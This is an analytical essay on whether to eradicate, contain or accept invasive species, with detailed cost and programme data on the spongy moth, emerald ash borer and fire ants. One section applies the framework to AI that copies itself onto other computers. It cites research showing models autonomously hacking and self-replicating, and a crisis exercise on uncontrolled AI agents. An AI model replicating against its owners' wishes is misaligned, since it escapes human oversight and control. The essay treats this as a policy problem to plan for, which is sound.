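# Choosing Containment over Eradication: Spongy Moth, Emerald Ash Borer, Fire Ants and Replicating AI

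## Eradication, containment and acceptance

A biological invasion happens when people carry a species, by accident or on purpose, into a region where it did not live before, and it breeds there, spreads and does harm. Often it has been breeding for years before anyone notices. The government that finds it has a limited budget and must choose a goal. It can try to remove the species completely, try to keep it within part of the country, or let it spread and spend the money on reducing the damage. The United States has made different choices for the spongy moth, the emerald ash borer and the red imported fire ant. A government that found an AI system copying itself from computer to computer would face the same decision.

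*Eradication* means removing every individual of a population from a defined area, so that the species is not expected to return unless someone reintroduces it. Australia eradicated equine influenza after a 2007 outbreak through movement restrictions, quarantine and vaccination, as Hester and Bland recount in *Prepare, Respond, and Recover* (2024), a textbook chapter on choosing between these strategies. Eradicating a weed means removing its seeds too. Scotch broom seeds can survive in the soil for 20 to 25 years, so crews have to keep coming back long after they have pulled the last visible plant.

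*Containment* means keeping a population within a limited range. Sometimes the aim is to stop the spread altogether. The Australian state of Victoria, for example, has set up management zones to limit the movement of phylloxera, an insect that attacks grapevines. *Slowing the spread* is a more modest form of containment, in which managers accept that the edge of the occupied area will move and pay to slow it. If a weed reaches a grain farm in fifteen years instead of five, the farmer avoids ten seasons of weeding costs and lost yield. The Victorian Government's *Invasive Plants and Animals Policy Framework* (2010) counts that delay as a benefit even where eradication is not feasible.

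*Suppression* means reducing a population within the range it occupies without trying to eliminate it. Australia did this to the prickly pear cactus by releasing an Argentine moth whose caterpillars eat it. Releasing a natural enemy like this is called biological control.

*Acceptance* means no longer trying to limit an invader's range and spending only on reducing its damage. In the Seychelles, rats threatened the black parrot with extinction. Extensive rat control did not help enough, so conservationists built rat-proof nesting boxes, and the parrots bred better even though the rats remained. A planner who has accepted an invader may still suppress it where it does the most harm, so suppression and acceptance can overlap, although Hester and Bland distinguish them as "impact reduction" and "mitigation".

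An eradication programme ends if it succeeds, while containment and suppression go on indefinitely. That makes eradication attractive to politicians but also hard to abandon, because officials who have already spent heavily are reluctant to write the money off. Many programmes begin as eradication and change to another goal when the pest proves too difficult. Hester and Bland object to this because containment can fail too, and they want agencies to assess whether it is feasible before adopting it as a fallback. All of these choices depend on *delimitation*, surveying to find how far an infestation extends. Agencies have to search widely enough to avoid missing colonies without wasting money on too large an area, and the invader keeps spreading while they survey.

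### How invasions spread

Many invaders spread in two ways. They move outward over short distances from where they already live, and the moving edge of the occupied area is the *population front*. Occasionally a few individuals also make a *jump*, a long-distance movement, usually by human transport, that starts an isolated colony ahead of the front. The colony grows, produces jumps of its own, and eventually merges with neighbouring colonies and the front.

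The spongy moth is the standard example of a species that spreads through both short movements and long jumps. Its young caterpillars drift on the wind for up to about 100 metres, while people carry the insect 5 to 5,000 kilometres (Liebhold, Keitt and colleagues, 2020, *Scale invariance in the spatial-dynamics of biological invasions*). The jumps make the invasion advance faster than short movements alone could. Some species rarely make such jumps. Muskrats, for example, spread across Europe as one continuous patch, apparently because they travel only short distances and people seldom moved them.

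To change the speed of spread, managers search for the invader and treat what they find in a *barrier zone*, a strip along the population front. Much of this work is finding and destroying young colonies before they merge.

Liebhold and colleagues argue that the same pattern occurs between continents. Most ant species that inspectors find at US ports are native to Africa, but they arrive mainly on shipments from parts of Central America that they had already invaded. A country that accepts an invader may therefore be spreading it to other countries, at a cost that its own budget does not include.

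The area a population occupies grows faster than the distance it spreads. Suppose a population starts at one point and its front advances v kilometres a year in every direction. After t years it occupies an area of A = πv²t². At 10 kilometres a year, that is about 31,000 square kilometres after ten years and about 126,000 after twenty. The area has quadrupled, but the front has only doubled in length, from roughly 630 to 1,260 kilometres. The work of searching all the occupied land therefore grows with the square of time, while work along the edge alone grows in proportion to time.

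Jumps complicate that comparison because every colony has its own edge. Nine separate colonies, each with a radius of 10 kilometres, cover the same area as a single patch with a radius of 30 kilometres, but their combined edge is three times as long. As long as they stay separate, they also spread into new land three times as fast.

### The invasion curve

Managers commonly picture an invasion with the *invasion curve*, which plots the area a species occupies against time. The line is nearly flat while the species lives in a few places, climbs steeply as colonies multiply, and levels off once the species has filled the suitable habitat. The curve is usually taken to mean that control costs rise and the odds of eradication fall as the invasion progresses.

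The Victorian Government's version, which others have adapted, assigns a policy to each stage of the curve and gives the economic return on spending. Prevention, before the species arrives, returns 100 for every 1 spent. Eradication, while there are a few localised populations, returns 25. Containment, during the rapid increase, returns 5 to 10, and protecting particular assets from a widespread species returns 1 to 5. *The Invasion Curve*, by Harvey and Mazzotti, applies the diagram to South Florida. It places the giant African land snail at the eradication stage, the tegu (a large South American lizard) at containment, and the Burmese python near the top of the curve. Nobody has an effective way to remove the python year-round across the landscape.

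There is decent evidence that eradication is more likely to succeed when the infested area is small. Hester and Bland cite a 2012 review of 136 eradication programmes against invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. The review tested whether success was associated with a quick reaction, good preparation, an island setting or a small infested area, and found a statistically significant relation only for area.

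The curve is only a rule of thumb. Antunes and Schamp (2017) point out in *Constructing Standard Invasion Curves from Herbarium Data* that species differ in how long the flat stretch lasts and how steep the climb is. Researchers also draw most plant curves from herbaria, which are collections of preserved specimens, so the curves reflect where and when botanists happened to collect. A plant has usually been growing wild for some time before anyone collects a specimen, so the recorded start of an invasion tends to be late.

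The return ratios need even more care. The Victorian Government describes them as a general trend and names biological control as an exception. Australia's biological control of weeds has returned about $23 for every dollar spent since 1903, close to the 25-to-1 return for eradication, even though biological control is typically used against widespread species. The ratios also compare different stages of an invasion, whereas a planner has to compare the options open at one stage. Once a pest has spread across several states, a planner can no longer get the 25-to-1 return that was available when it occupied a few farms.

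### Three insects

The spongy moth (*Lymantria dispar*, until recently the "gypsy moth") comes from Europe, North Africa and Asia. Étienne Léopold Trouvelot, an artist and amateur entomologist, accidentally released it behind his house in Medford, Massachusetts, in 1868 or 1869, and his neighbours began complaining of caterpillars about twelve years later. The caterpillars feed on more than 300 kinds of tree and shrub, preferring oaks, and several years of severe leaf loss in a row can kill a tree. *Slow the Spread* (Coleman and Liebhold, 2023) puts the cumulative defoliation since the 1920s at over 39 million hectares. The moth still occupies only about a third of the US range where it could find food. A federal and state programme has slowed its spread along the edge of its current range since 2000, and the United States eradicates colonies that turn up far beyond that edge.

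The emerald ash borer (*Agrilus planipennis*) is a green beetle from Asia whose larvae tunnel under the bark of ash trees and kill them. Officials identified it near Detroit in 2002, but it had probably arrived during the 1990s. It attacks the upper canopy of large trees before the main trunk, so early infestations are hard to see from the ground. Hester and Bland describe how the policy moved from eradication to containment, then to controlling outlying populations, and finally to biological control, when the federal government was giving up its quarantine. They put the cost to cities, property owners, nurseries and the timber trade at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

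The red imported fire ant (*Solenopsis invicta*) reached the port of Mobile, Alabama, from South America in the 1930s or early 1940s. Its stings are painful and can cause severe allergic reactions, and it harms crops, livestock and ground-nesting animals. The United States tried to eradicate it with insecticides, most famously mirex, but failed. The country now lives with the ant across the South. Australia found the ant in Queensland in 2001 and has been trying to eradicate it for more than twenty years.

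### Comparing costs that fall in different years

Eradication concentrates its costs in a few years, while containment and acceptance spread theirs over decades. Economists compare these costs by converting them to *present value*, the sum that would grow to cover a future payment if invested today. The *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which they reduce the value of future costs and benefits relative to present ones. At a discount rate r, a cost of X t years from now has a present value of X/(1 + r)^t, and a cost of X every year forever, starting next year, has a present value of X/r.

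If an invader costs $10 million a year for ever, in control work and remaining damage, the present value of that cost at a 5 per cent discount rate is $10 million ÷ 0.05 = $200 million. A one-off eradication at $300 million would cost more than living with the invader. At 2 per cent the present value rises to $500 million, and eradication is cheaper if it works. If it fails, the government has to pay for the invader as well, so eradication is worth attempting in this example only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent.

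Kaiser and Roumasset reach the same result about discounting in *Optimal Public Control of Exotic Species*, using a general model they built to study the brown tree snake's threat to Hawaii. A lower discount rate makes eradication more likely to be the best plan. They doubt that eradication will often be an option, though, because a species that has established itself in a new place has already shown that it can adapt there.

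Discounting is also part of the case for slowing an invader that will eventually spread everywhere. At 5 per cent, $100 million of damage ten years from now has a present value of about $61 million, and the same damage twenty years from now about $38 million. The ten-year delay is therefore worth about $23 million, not counting the value of any trees that live longer because of it.

### The same question for replicating AI

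*Replicating AI* means an AI system that can set up working copies of itself on other computers without a person doing each step. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues showed that AI models can do this on deliberately vulnerable test machines. If such a system began to spread against its owners' wishes, officials would face the same problem as pest planners, with a growing population, uncertain surveys and limited means. Eradication would mean disabling every copy. RAND has already run a crisis exercise in which participants had to advise the US President about uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure.

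It is less obvious what counts as an individual AI. The definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires a complete working replica, including the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) adapts population models from ecology and counts active AI systems that can help add more. The added systems need not be exact copies, and the count excludes files of weights that nobody is running. That is sensible for measuring growth, but it leaves out something important for eradication, because a stored file could restart the population much as buried seed restarts a weed.

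The term "range" also needs translating for replicating AI. Copies can travel between continents over a network as easily as between neighbouring machines, so almost all of their movement would resemble jumps, and a front on a map would mean little. One could define the range as the computers now running copies. A definition closer to the ecological one would cover the kinds of places where copies have established themselves, such as rented cloud servers, company networks or home computers, or the countries that host them. Containment would then mean keeping copies out of some of those places, such as the data centres of the large cloud companies, while they keep running in others.

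## The case for slowing the spread: spongy moth

Supporters of slowing the spongy moth's spread point out that the moth damages the same forests repeatedly. Once it settles in a region, outbreaks occur every five to ten years and last one to three years. So even if the moth eventually reaches a county, a ten-year delay spares the county one or two outbreaks, along with the dead oaks, spraying bills and caterpillars crawling over people's houses.

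Sharov, Leonard and colleagues (2002) made the case for slowing the moth's spread in *A National Program to Contain the Gypsy Moth*, soon after the national programme began. Scientists had long accepted that they could not eliminate the moth from North America, and Sharov and colleagues doubted that anyone could halt its advance completely. But the moth spreads slowly, because females of the North American population cannot fly, and the team expected it to take at least another century to fill the forests that suit it. Without intervention, it would spread to about 40,000 square kilometres of new land each year. They expected the programme to cut that to 20,000 or less, for just under $11 million a year.

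The further a place lies ahead of the front, the more delay it gains. If the front is x kilometres away and managers cut its speed from v₀ to v₁, it arrives x/v₁ − x/v₀ years later. The programme puts unmanaged spread at 19.6 kilometres a year and sets its upper limit for managed spread at 7.8. At those speeds, a forest 100 kilometres ahead gains about 8 years and a forest 400 kilometres ahead gains about 31. Discounting reduces the value of the longer delay, because the damage there would have come later anyway.

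### From eradication to slowing the spread

The first campaign tried to eradicate the moth and failed. Crews scraped egg masses off trees and burned them, or killed them with boiling water and creosote. They wrapped trunks in burlap to trap climbing caterpillars, which they killed every day, and they sprayed arsenic compounds. Coleman and Liebhold date federal involvement to 1906, when Congress paid for work on an outbreak in Massachusetts and a search abroad for natural enemies. Entomologists released 34 species of parasites and predators, of which 12 established themselves, with no clear effect on the moth's numbers.

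Officials next tried to stop the moth with a barrier zone, set up in 1923 from Canada to Long Island along the Champlain and Hudson valleys. It slowed the moth, but by 1939 the moth had infested the whole zone, and funding ended in 1941 when the United States entered the Second World War. A second zone, from the Adirondacks to the Allegheny Plateau, lasted from 1953 to 1958 and relied on DDT. The moth crossed that zone too, and Rachel Carson later attacked the spraying in *Silent Spring* (1962).

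A better way of finding moths changed the prospects. Females attract males with a sex pheromone, which chemists identified and learned to make around 1970. Traps baited with the synthetic version catch males from colonies far too sparse to notice by looking at the trees. The older method, counting egg masses by hand, was too expensive to use over a large area.

Federal and state agencies then tested the new methods at increasing scale. A project in Maryland from 1983 to 1987 covered about 20,000 hectares, but moth numbers there were too low to tell whether the treatments had worked. The Appalachian project of 1988 to 1992 covered 38 counties in Virginia and West Virginia, about 5.2 million hectares. A pilot of Slow the Spread, which ran from 1992 to 1999 in parts of Virginia, West Virginia, North Carolina and Michigan, aimed to roughly halve the speed of the front. The national programme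 began in August 2000 and raised the target to a 60 per cent reduction, which is the source of the 7.8 kilometres a year limit. The programme's record cannot show whether that is the best target spread rate, because the answer depends on marginal costs.

Slowing the front is one part of a national strategy. Behind the front, state agencies suppress outbreaks. Far ahead of it, agencies eradicate isolated colonies, and quarantine rules restrict the movement of firewood, nursery plants and other things that carry eggs. Coleman and Liebhold's contributors think slowing the front would stop working without the quarantines and distant eradications, because people would keep starting colonies beyond the barrier zone.

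### Finding and treating colonies ahead of the front

Drifting caterpillars alone would extend the moth's range by about 2 kilometres a year. Between 1960 and 1990 the front moved roughly ten times as fast because the moth also jumped ahead of it, mostly as egg masses on trailers, garden furniture and nursery stock. Most of the speed therefore comes from the colonies these jumps start. They stay small and separate for a few years, and the programme is designed to find them in that time.

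Each spring and summer, about 175 seasonal trappers hang pheromone traps on a grid. The programme placed an average of about 68,000 traps a year between 2000 and 2020. A computer interpolates the catches to draw the *10-moth line*, along which a trap would be expected to catch ten males in a season. Managers treat this line as the population front and redraw the programme's zones around it every year.

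| Zone | Position | Width | Distance between traps | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring zone II | Furthest back, in infested land | 40–50 km | 8 km | Measuring growth and spread |
| Monitoring zone I | Infested land nearer the front | 30–40 km | 5 km | Measuring growth and spread |
| Action area | Starts about 10 km ahead of the 10-moth line | 100 km | 2 km in the nearer half, 3 km in the farther half | Finding and treating colonies |

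A computer program called the *decision algorithm* then searches the action area for places where traps caught more moths than the surrounding traps. For each suspect colony, it recommends doing nothing, setting a finer grid of traps, or treating. Distance matters as well as numbers, because the front will soon absorb a nearby colony anyway, while a distant one can pull the front a long way forward. The colonies it recommended treating averaged 45 kilometres from the infested area and a highest catch of 92 moths in one trap. Those it recommended leaving alone averaged 18 kilometres and 28 moths.

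State and federal managers review the algorithm's recommendations each autumn and can overrule them. In Wisconsin they often treat colonies that the algorithm would leave untreated, because small colonies are more likely to survive there. Where the edge of a colony is uncertain, they first map it with traps 250 metres to 1 kilometre apart. Finding a colony, mapping it and treating it can take three seasons.

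Managers treat dense colonies with Btk (*Bacillus thuringiensis* var. *kurstaki*), a soil bacterium that kills caterpillars when they eat it. They usually use it where a trap has caught more than 60 males, or where someone has found eggs or pupae. Aircraft spray it in spring while the caterpillars are very young, usually twice, seven to ten days apart. It breaks down in less than a week, but it can also kill caterpillars of other species that eat it.

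The programme treats sparser colonies with *mating disruption*. Shortly before the adults fly, aircraft scatter droplets of synthetic pheromone over the forest. The scent is then everywhere, so males fail to find females, and unmated females lay eggs that do not hatch. The treatment affects only the spongy moth. According to the Indiana Department of Natural Resources' *Economic Analysis* (2024), it cost $7.11 an acre, against about $106 for two sprayings of Btk. The programme has used it on 88 per cent of the area treated.

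Managers can eliminate a colony without killing every moth. Adults live for about a week, and where they are sparse many females never mate. Below a certain density, a population shrinks instead of growing, which ecologists call an *Allee effect*. A treated colony that falls below that density will usually die out by itself, provided few new moths arrive. Mating disruption also raises the density the colony needs to survive. This helps explain how the programme can slow a front more than 2,000 kilometres long by treating only about 0.8 per cent of the action area each year.

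Trappers return after each treatment to check whether it worked. Between 2002 and 2020, managers counted 91 per cent of mating disruption treatments and 81 per cent of insecticide treatments as full or partial successes. They judge success by how far trap catches fell, so a partial success may leave some moths behind.

### The record and the bill

Coleman and Liebhold's volume covers the programme's first two decades. The algorithm flagged an average of 730 suspect colonies a year and recommended treating 13 per cent of them. Managers treated more than that, about 151 a year. From 2000 to 2020 they treated 3.76 million hectares, although that total can count the same forest more than once. The front advanced an average of 2.6 kilometres a year, which the programme describes as an 87 per cent reduction.

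Regional results differed widely from the average. The front advanced 9.6 kilometres a year in the north, mainly Wisconsin and Minnesota, and 1.6 kilometres a year in the south. Across Illinois, Indiana and Ohio it retreated by 2.3 kilometres a year, and the edge of the action area there moved back about 90 kilometres into land that the moth had already occupied. The yearly results were just as uneven. The whole front retreated nearly 10 kilometres in 2004 but advanced 18 kilometres in 2008, almost as fast as the programme's figure for unmanaged spread. The programme missed its target in five of the years after 2000.

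Slowing the spread cost $238 million from 2000 to 2020, or about $11.3 million a year. The federal government paid $183 million and the states paid most of the rest. In an average year, about $5.5 million went to treatment, $4.6 million to trapping, and the remainder to overheads and research. Managers aim to split federal money evenly between trapping and treatment, but the cost of each trap, including labour and data handling, rose from $47 in 2001 to $101 in 2020. As federal funding fell over the same period, the split moved towards 60:40 in favour of trapping.

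Managers protect trapping from budget cuts because they cannot treat colonies they have not found. When federal money first fell, they narrowed the action area from 100 kilometres to 90 in 2007 and 80 in 2008. The front then sped up in the land they had left out, and by 2010 they had restored the full width. In 2012 and 2013 they spaced the traps 3 kilometres apart throughout the action area, and found that the wider grid missed new colonies. Since 2014 they have used the wider spacing only in the farther half, which saves about $1.17 million a year, and they have measured no loss of effect. Tobin (2008), in *Cost analysis and biological ramifications*, had already estimated how the speed of the front would change at different levels of funding.

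### The baseline behind the 87 per cent

The 87 per cent comes from dividing 2.6 by 19.6 and subtracting the result from one. Both numbers are uncertain, but 19.6 is much less reliable. It is the average of two mid-range estimates of how fast the moth used to spread, applied to the whole front and to every year.

The moth has not always spread that fast. In 1939, seventy years after its escape, it had just finished infesting the Hudson Valley barrier, roughly 220 kilometres from Medford. That is an average of about 3 kilometres a year, close to what the programme achieves now. The comparison is unfair to the programme in one way, because those seventy years included the slow first decades of the invasion and a lot of control work. But it shows how much the average rate depends on the period chosen. Sharov and colleagues give a rate of about 21 kilometres a year for 1960 to 1990, and between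 21 and 26 for the central Appalachians just before treatment began.

Geography matters at least as much. On the coastal plain of Virginia and North Carolina, summer heat kills eggs and caterpillars, which researchers link to the moth's retreat there. Along the border of Illinois and Indiana, farmland breaks the forest into scattered patches where colonies rarely take hold. In *Optimal strategies for utilizing host plant distributions to slow the spread*, Lampert and Liebhold study how managers could use such gaps to contain the moth more cheaply. Even without treatment, the moth would probably have spread through places like these at well under 19.6 kilometres a year, so a uniform baseline overstates how much the programme slowed it.

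In the north, where forest is plentiful, the front's advance of 9.6 kilometres a year is 51 per cent below the baseline, a substantial reduction but short of the 60 per cent target. The size of the reduction also depends on how spread is averaged. If each of the twelve zones in which the programme measures spread has equal weight, the mean is 4.2 kilometres a year, 79 per cent below the baseline.

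The more modest claim, that the programme has met its 60 per cent target overall, is better supported. The front has advanced by an average of 2.6 kilometres a year, so the claim holds if it would have moved at least 6.5 kilometres a year without management. The Indiana Department of Natural Resources' *Economic Analysis* (2026) attributes a new estimate of unmanaged spread to Sonia Bruck, a Forest Service economist. The estimate, 12.2 miles (19.6 kilometres) a year, exactly matches the old baseline. The state does not give the method, so it is hard to know how independent the two figures are.

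Yearly figures are even less reliable than the averages. Indiana's front retreated 12.8 kilometres in 2022, advanced 17.4 in 2023, retreated 13.6 in 2024 and barely moved in 2025. Breeding populations don't move back and forth like that. Storms sometimes blow male moths far ahead of any females, and traps catch them there. The front also seems to advance a year after outbreaks well behind it, probably because people carry more egg masses out of heavily infested areas.

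### What the early model showed

In *Model of slowing the spread of gypsy moth with a barrier zone*, Sharov and Liebhold (1998) tried to determine how much treatment itself contributes to slowing the spread. Their model requires the rate at which new colonies start at each distance ahead of the front and the number of moths in a colony of a given age.

In a patch of forest that the front is about to reach, a colony of age *a* years began when the front was *va* kilometres away, where *v* is the front's speed in kilometres per year. If colonies start at rate *b*(*x*) at distance *x* from the front, and a colony of age *a* has *n*(*a*) moths, the number of moths in the patch is the sum of *b*(*va*) × *n*(*a*) over all ages. The front arrives when that sum reaches a fixed density.

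Suppose managers destroy every colony that starts more than a certain distance ahead of the front. This removes the oldest and largest colonies from the sum. The younger colonies close to the front then need longer to grow before the patch reaches the same density, so the front moves more slowly. It still moves, because nobody is treating those nearby colonies.

The model predicted that a 100-kilometre zone would slow the front by 54 per cent. In the central Appalachians, the front had slowed by 59 per cent since 1990, when managers began destroying isolated colonies there. The agreement is good evidence that such colonies account for more than half of the moth's rate of spread in those mountains, and it helped persuade officials to adopt the approach nationally.

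This comparison is a weaker test of the model than it looks. Sharov and Liebhold set the model's parameters using trap data from the same projects they then compared it with, so the test was not independent. There was also no untreated stretch of front to compare with over the same years, which matters because another cause of slowing appeared at about the same time. In 1989 researchers in Connecticut found a Japanese fungus, *Entomophaga maimaiga*, killing large numbers of caterpillars, and it soon spread across the moth's range. The fungus often ends outbreaks, and fewer outbreaks would mean fewer egg masses for people to carry ahead of the front. No one knows how much of the 59 per cent is due to the fungus.

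The north's 51 per cent reduction is close to the model's prediction of 54 per cent, but the national figure of 87 per cent is far above it. The difference probably comes partly from improvements the model did not assume, such as cheaper mating disruption, and partly from heat, farmland and a generous baseline. The spread sped up after managers narrowed the action area, which is useful evidence that the programme works because the fungus cannot explain the change. However, large outbreaks behind the front in 2008 make even that episode hard to interpret.

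### What the benefit estimates rest on

The economic case still depends on two studies that W. A. Leuschner, a forest economist at Virginia Tech, carried out in the 1990s. The 1996 study, done with colleagues, estimated the cost of outbreaks in lost timber, spoiled or cancelled recreation, and spraying and replacing trees around homes. The benefits of slowing the front by 60 per cent came to 2.78 times the cost using the 1991 method, which counted only one-time damage, and 21.6 times the cost using the 1996 method, which counted damage every year. The second method is closer to the supporters' argument, which is about recurring damage.

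Officials later converted these results into a value per square mile of land kept free of the moth, which is $3,775 on the first-year count and $29,315 on the yearly count. Sharov and colleagues expected the programme to save 7,800 square miles a year from invasion for about $11 million, or $1,400 a square mile. Counting only first-year damage, a fair estimate on Leuschner's assumptions is that the programme's benefits are about 2.7 times its cost.

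Indiana's official ratios are much higher and vary widely from year to year. In 2024 the state put the benefit of its part of the programme at 12.1 times the cost. The Indiana Department of Natural Resources' *Economic Analysis* (2025) gave a ratio of 8.5, and the 2026 ratio was 260. That thirtyfold rise did not come from a matching increase in the harm the moth does.

| Indiana's calculation | 2024 | 2026 |
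|---|---|---|
| Length of front | 150.4 miles | 135 miles |
| Assumed reduction in speed | 7.3 miles a year | 7.3 miles a year |
| Value per square mile | $3,775 | $3,775 |
| Total benefit | $4,144,723 | $3,720,330 |
| Area to be treated | 24,524 acres | 650 acres |
| Total cost | $341,473 | $14,302 |
| Benefit divided by cost | 12.1 | 260 |

The benefit is the product of the first three rows and does not include the amount of work the state does that year. In 2026 Indiana planned to treat far less forest, so its cost fell by 96 per cent, while the benefit fell by only 10 per cent because the front was slightly shorter. By this formula, treating a single acre would give an even better ratio of benefit to cost. The calculation counts the combined effect of years of earlier treatment, the trap grid and neighbouring states' work as a benefit of that year's spraying. It also omits the cost of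 the trap grid, which takes up about half the national budget.

The problem is clearer in a second document, in which the Indiana Department of Natural Resources (2024) assessed a separate project to eradicate a colony south of the action area and credited it with the same $4,144,723 benefit. The project cost $78,376, giving a benefit-cost ratio of 53 to 1. Counting the benefit once and adding the two projects' costs gives a ratio of about 10 to 1, still excluding the cost of the traps.

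The $14,302 spent on treating the 650 acres was still a bargain if a small colony there would otherwise have pulled the front forward by a few miles. To find out, the state would have to compare the front's likely path with and without the treatment, and a fixed value per mile of front can't show that difference.

The only later assessment of the whole programme is Erin Sills's, from 2008. Coleman and Liebhold's volume gives her ratio of costs to benefits as 1 to 3, and the net present value as $21 million to $33 million for 2006 to 2026. These figures are hard to reconcile, because spending $11.3 million a year for twenty years has a present value of about $140 million at a 5 per cent discount rate, and a net gain of $33 million would put the benefits at only about 1.2 times the costs. For both figures to be right, she must have compared the benefits with a much smaller cost than that of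 the full programme.

Leuschner's values are also old. His first study came out two years after researchers noticed the fungus, so it can hardly reflect the fungus's later effect on outbreaks and may overstate the damage. Inflation would make the values too low if nobody has updated the dollar amounts, and Indiana used the same $3,775 in both 2024 and 2026. Bruck presented newer research on the programme's economics in May 2026, in a webinar that the Forest Service lists as *Tracking Spongy Moth Defoliations and the Economics of Slowing the Spread* (2026). Until agencies adopt new damage estimates, the claim that slowing the spread pays about three times its cost will rest on forests and prices of thirty years ago.

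### A programme funded one year at a time

Slowing the spread has no final year, so it needs a new appropriation every year. Managers want to know their budget by December so they can hire trappers, sign contracts with pilots and complete environmental reviews before the caterpillars hatch in April and May. Federal awards have often come late, and since 2018 managers have dropped between 24,000 and 40,000 hectares of planned treatment for lack of money.

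In 2025 the delay kept some states from spraying in spring. The Minnesota Department of Agriculture (2025) cancelled Btk treatment of 2,752 acres in five counties because federal funds had not arrived in time. The state had sprayed every spring for two decades, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota cancels invasive moth treatment after federal funds cut* (2025). Mark Abrahamson, who directs plant protection for the state, told the newspaper that Minnesota could recover from one missed spraying, at a higher cost, as long as it still ran the summer trap survey, but would fall years behind without the survey. North Carolina had the same problem. Its agriculture department announced in *Spongy moth treatments postponed for Eastern and Central North Carolina counties* (2025) that it was postponing treatments in three counties and would treat individual trees in the worst places.

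Minnesota still sent out planes that July to disrupt the moths' mating, according to KAXE's *Yellow planes spray to disrupt invasive spongy moth mating* (2025). The state also placed part of Grand Rapids, one of the cities that had lost its spraying, under an emergency quarantine until June 2026. Residents of the quarantined area had to inspect anything they kept outdoors before moving it out.

The 2026 season went ahead, and the Forest Service completed its treatments with partners in 11 states, according to its *Invasive species* page. Wisconsin's agriculture department announced flights over eight western counties in *Spongy Moth Aerial Treatments to Begin in May* (2026). Minnesota proposed managing 16 areas in four counties, according to Carlton County's *Spongy Moth Management is Proposed in Aitkin, Carlton, Pine, and St. Louis* (2026). Two of those counties, Carlton and St. Louis, had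 lost spraying the year before. That fits the state's warning that untreated colonies would grow and spread, but trap catches vary too much for one season to confirm it.

The larger threat is to the Forest Service's budget for state, private and tribal forestry, which pays for cooperation with the states and includes Slow the Spread as a small item. *Forest chief bows to Congress on state and local grants* (Heller, 2026) reported that in 2025 the agency had diverted as much as $43 million from state and local grants to pay for staff reductions. The Trump administration proposed a deep cut for fiscal 2026, but Congress appropriated $310 million. The administration asked for cuts again for fiscal 2027. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Forest Service chief Tom Schultz promised to spend whatever Congress approved, and lawmakers had shown little interest in cutting money for their own states.

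If funding stopped, the front would speed up again, but the programme would still have delayed its arrival in the land ahead. In twenty years at 2.6 kilometres a year, the front moved 52 kilometres. An unmanaged front moving at 19.6 kilometres a year would have covered that distance in under three years, so the programme has delayed the moth by about 17 years. If the true unmanaged speed was only 10 kilometres a year, the delay is still nearly 15 years. In the north, on the programme's own baseline, it is closer to 10 years. An eradication campaign that loses its funding before the last colony is gone achieves much less for the money spent.

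## The case for eradication: fire ants in Australia and other campaigns

Successful eradication ends both the spending and the damage, so even a very expensive campaign can cost less than containing a pest forever.

Eradication also keeps a country from passing the pest on to others. The fire ants found in Brisbane in February 2001 had probably come from America in shipping containers, according to *Context*, the opening chapter of a 2024 report by the Australian Senate's Rural and Regional Affairs and Transport References Committee. Fire ants from the United States also turned up at the Port of Brisbane in 2021 (National Fire Ant Eradication Program, 2023). Australian taxpayers are thus paying to eradicate ants that spread from a population the United States stopped trying to eradicate decades ago.

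### What another attempt would cost

An independent panel made the fullest case for eradication when it reviewed the Australian campaign after twenty years. Its report, *National Red Imported Fire Ant Eradication Program Strategic Review* (Scott-Orr, Gruber and Zacharin, 2021), cited a forecast that fire ants would cost Australia A$2 billion a year by 2030 if they spread freely. The forecast also included up to 140,000 medical consultations and 3,000 severe allergic reactions a year. The panel then compared three strategies for south-east Queensland, the region around Brisbane where the ants live.

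| Strategy | National programme, per year | Queensland and others, per year | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eradicate | A$200–300 million | A$100–250 million | No fire ants in the region by 2032 |
| Contain and suppress | A$150–250 million | A$150–350 million or more | Ants confined to the region |
| Wind down | None given | Damage of up to A$2 billion | Ants spread nationwide |

Eradication and containment cost about the same each year, but eradication is supposed to end. At the midpoints of the panel's ranges and a 5 per cent discount rate, ten years of eradication at A$425 million a year has a present value of about A$3.3 billion, compared with A$9 billion for permanent containment at A$450 million a year. If eradication failed after ten years and Australia then paid for permanent containment, the total would be about A$8.8 billion. This is still slightly less than the cost of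 containment from the start, so on these figures eradication is worth attempting whatever its chance of success.

The eradication option includes the same work along the edge of the infestation as the containment option, so the country gets containment while it attempts eradication. Choosing containment alone saves money on treating the interior, but councils, businesses and households there then have to manage the ants themselves.

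The conclusion depends on the estimates, though. If eradication costs A$550 million a year, the panel's highest estimate, and containment costs A$300 million, its lowest, the attempt needs a slightly better than even chance of success to be worthwhile. The panel warned that its figures were rough, and the federal agriculture department later told senators that nobody had fully costed them. The panel also expected preventive work to continue after 2032 while surveyors proved that the ants were gone.

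### How crews remove fire ants

A colony can hold 200,000 to 400,000 workers, so crews use bait that the workers carry to the queen. One kind contains a fast-acting insecticide that spreads through the colony and kills workers, larvae and queen within one to four weeks. The other contains a growth regulator that sterilises the queen and stops young ants from maturing. Once the existing workers die, none are left to feed the queen, and the colony collapses in three to four months. Where a nest endangers people or animals, crews flood it with the insecticide fipronil instead.

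Crews treat every targeted property within 10 kilometres of an infestation, whether or not anyone has seen ants there. Helicopters spread bait over large properties, and staff on foot or in small vehicles cover the rest. The Senate committee describes the full sequence as up to six rounds of bait over two years, followed by five years of intensive surveillance. Surveyors use trained dogs, field inspections and aircraft with remote sensing equipment.

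The ants come in two forms, which spread differently. In colonies with one queen, new queens mate in the air and may fly up to 30 kilometres before nesting. Colonies with many queens mostly spread by budding, in which a queen mates inside the nest and starts another close by. The many-queen form reaches higher densities, up to 50 million ants a hectare.

Crews have changed the order in which they treat the land. A ten-year plan that began in 2017 started in the farmland west of Brisbane and worked east, leaving the city until last. Public reports of ants doubled in two years during that wait. Under the current plan, for 2023 to 2027, crews start with a horseshoe-shaped band around the infestation, running from Moreton Bay in the north through the Lockyer Valley in the west to the Gold Coast. They search and treat this band, then move it inwards as they clear land. Inside the band, a separate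 Queensland taskforce suppresses the ants and helps councils and residents bait their own land until the band reaches them.

### Twenty-five years of trying

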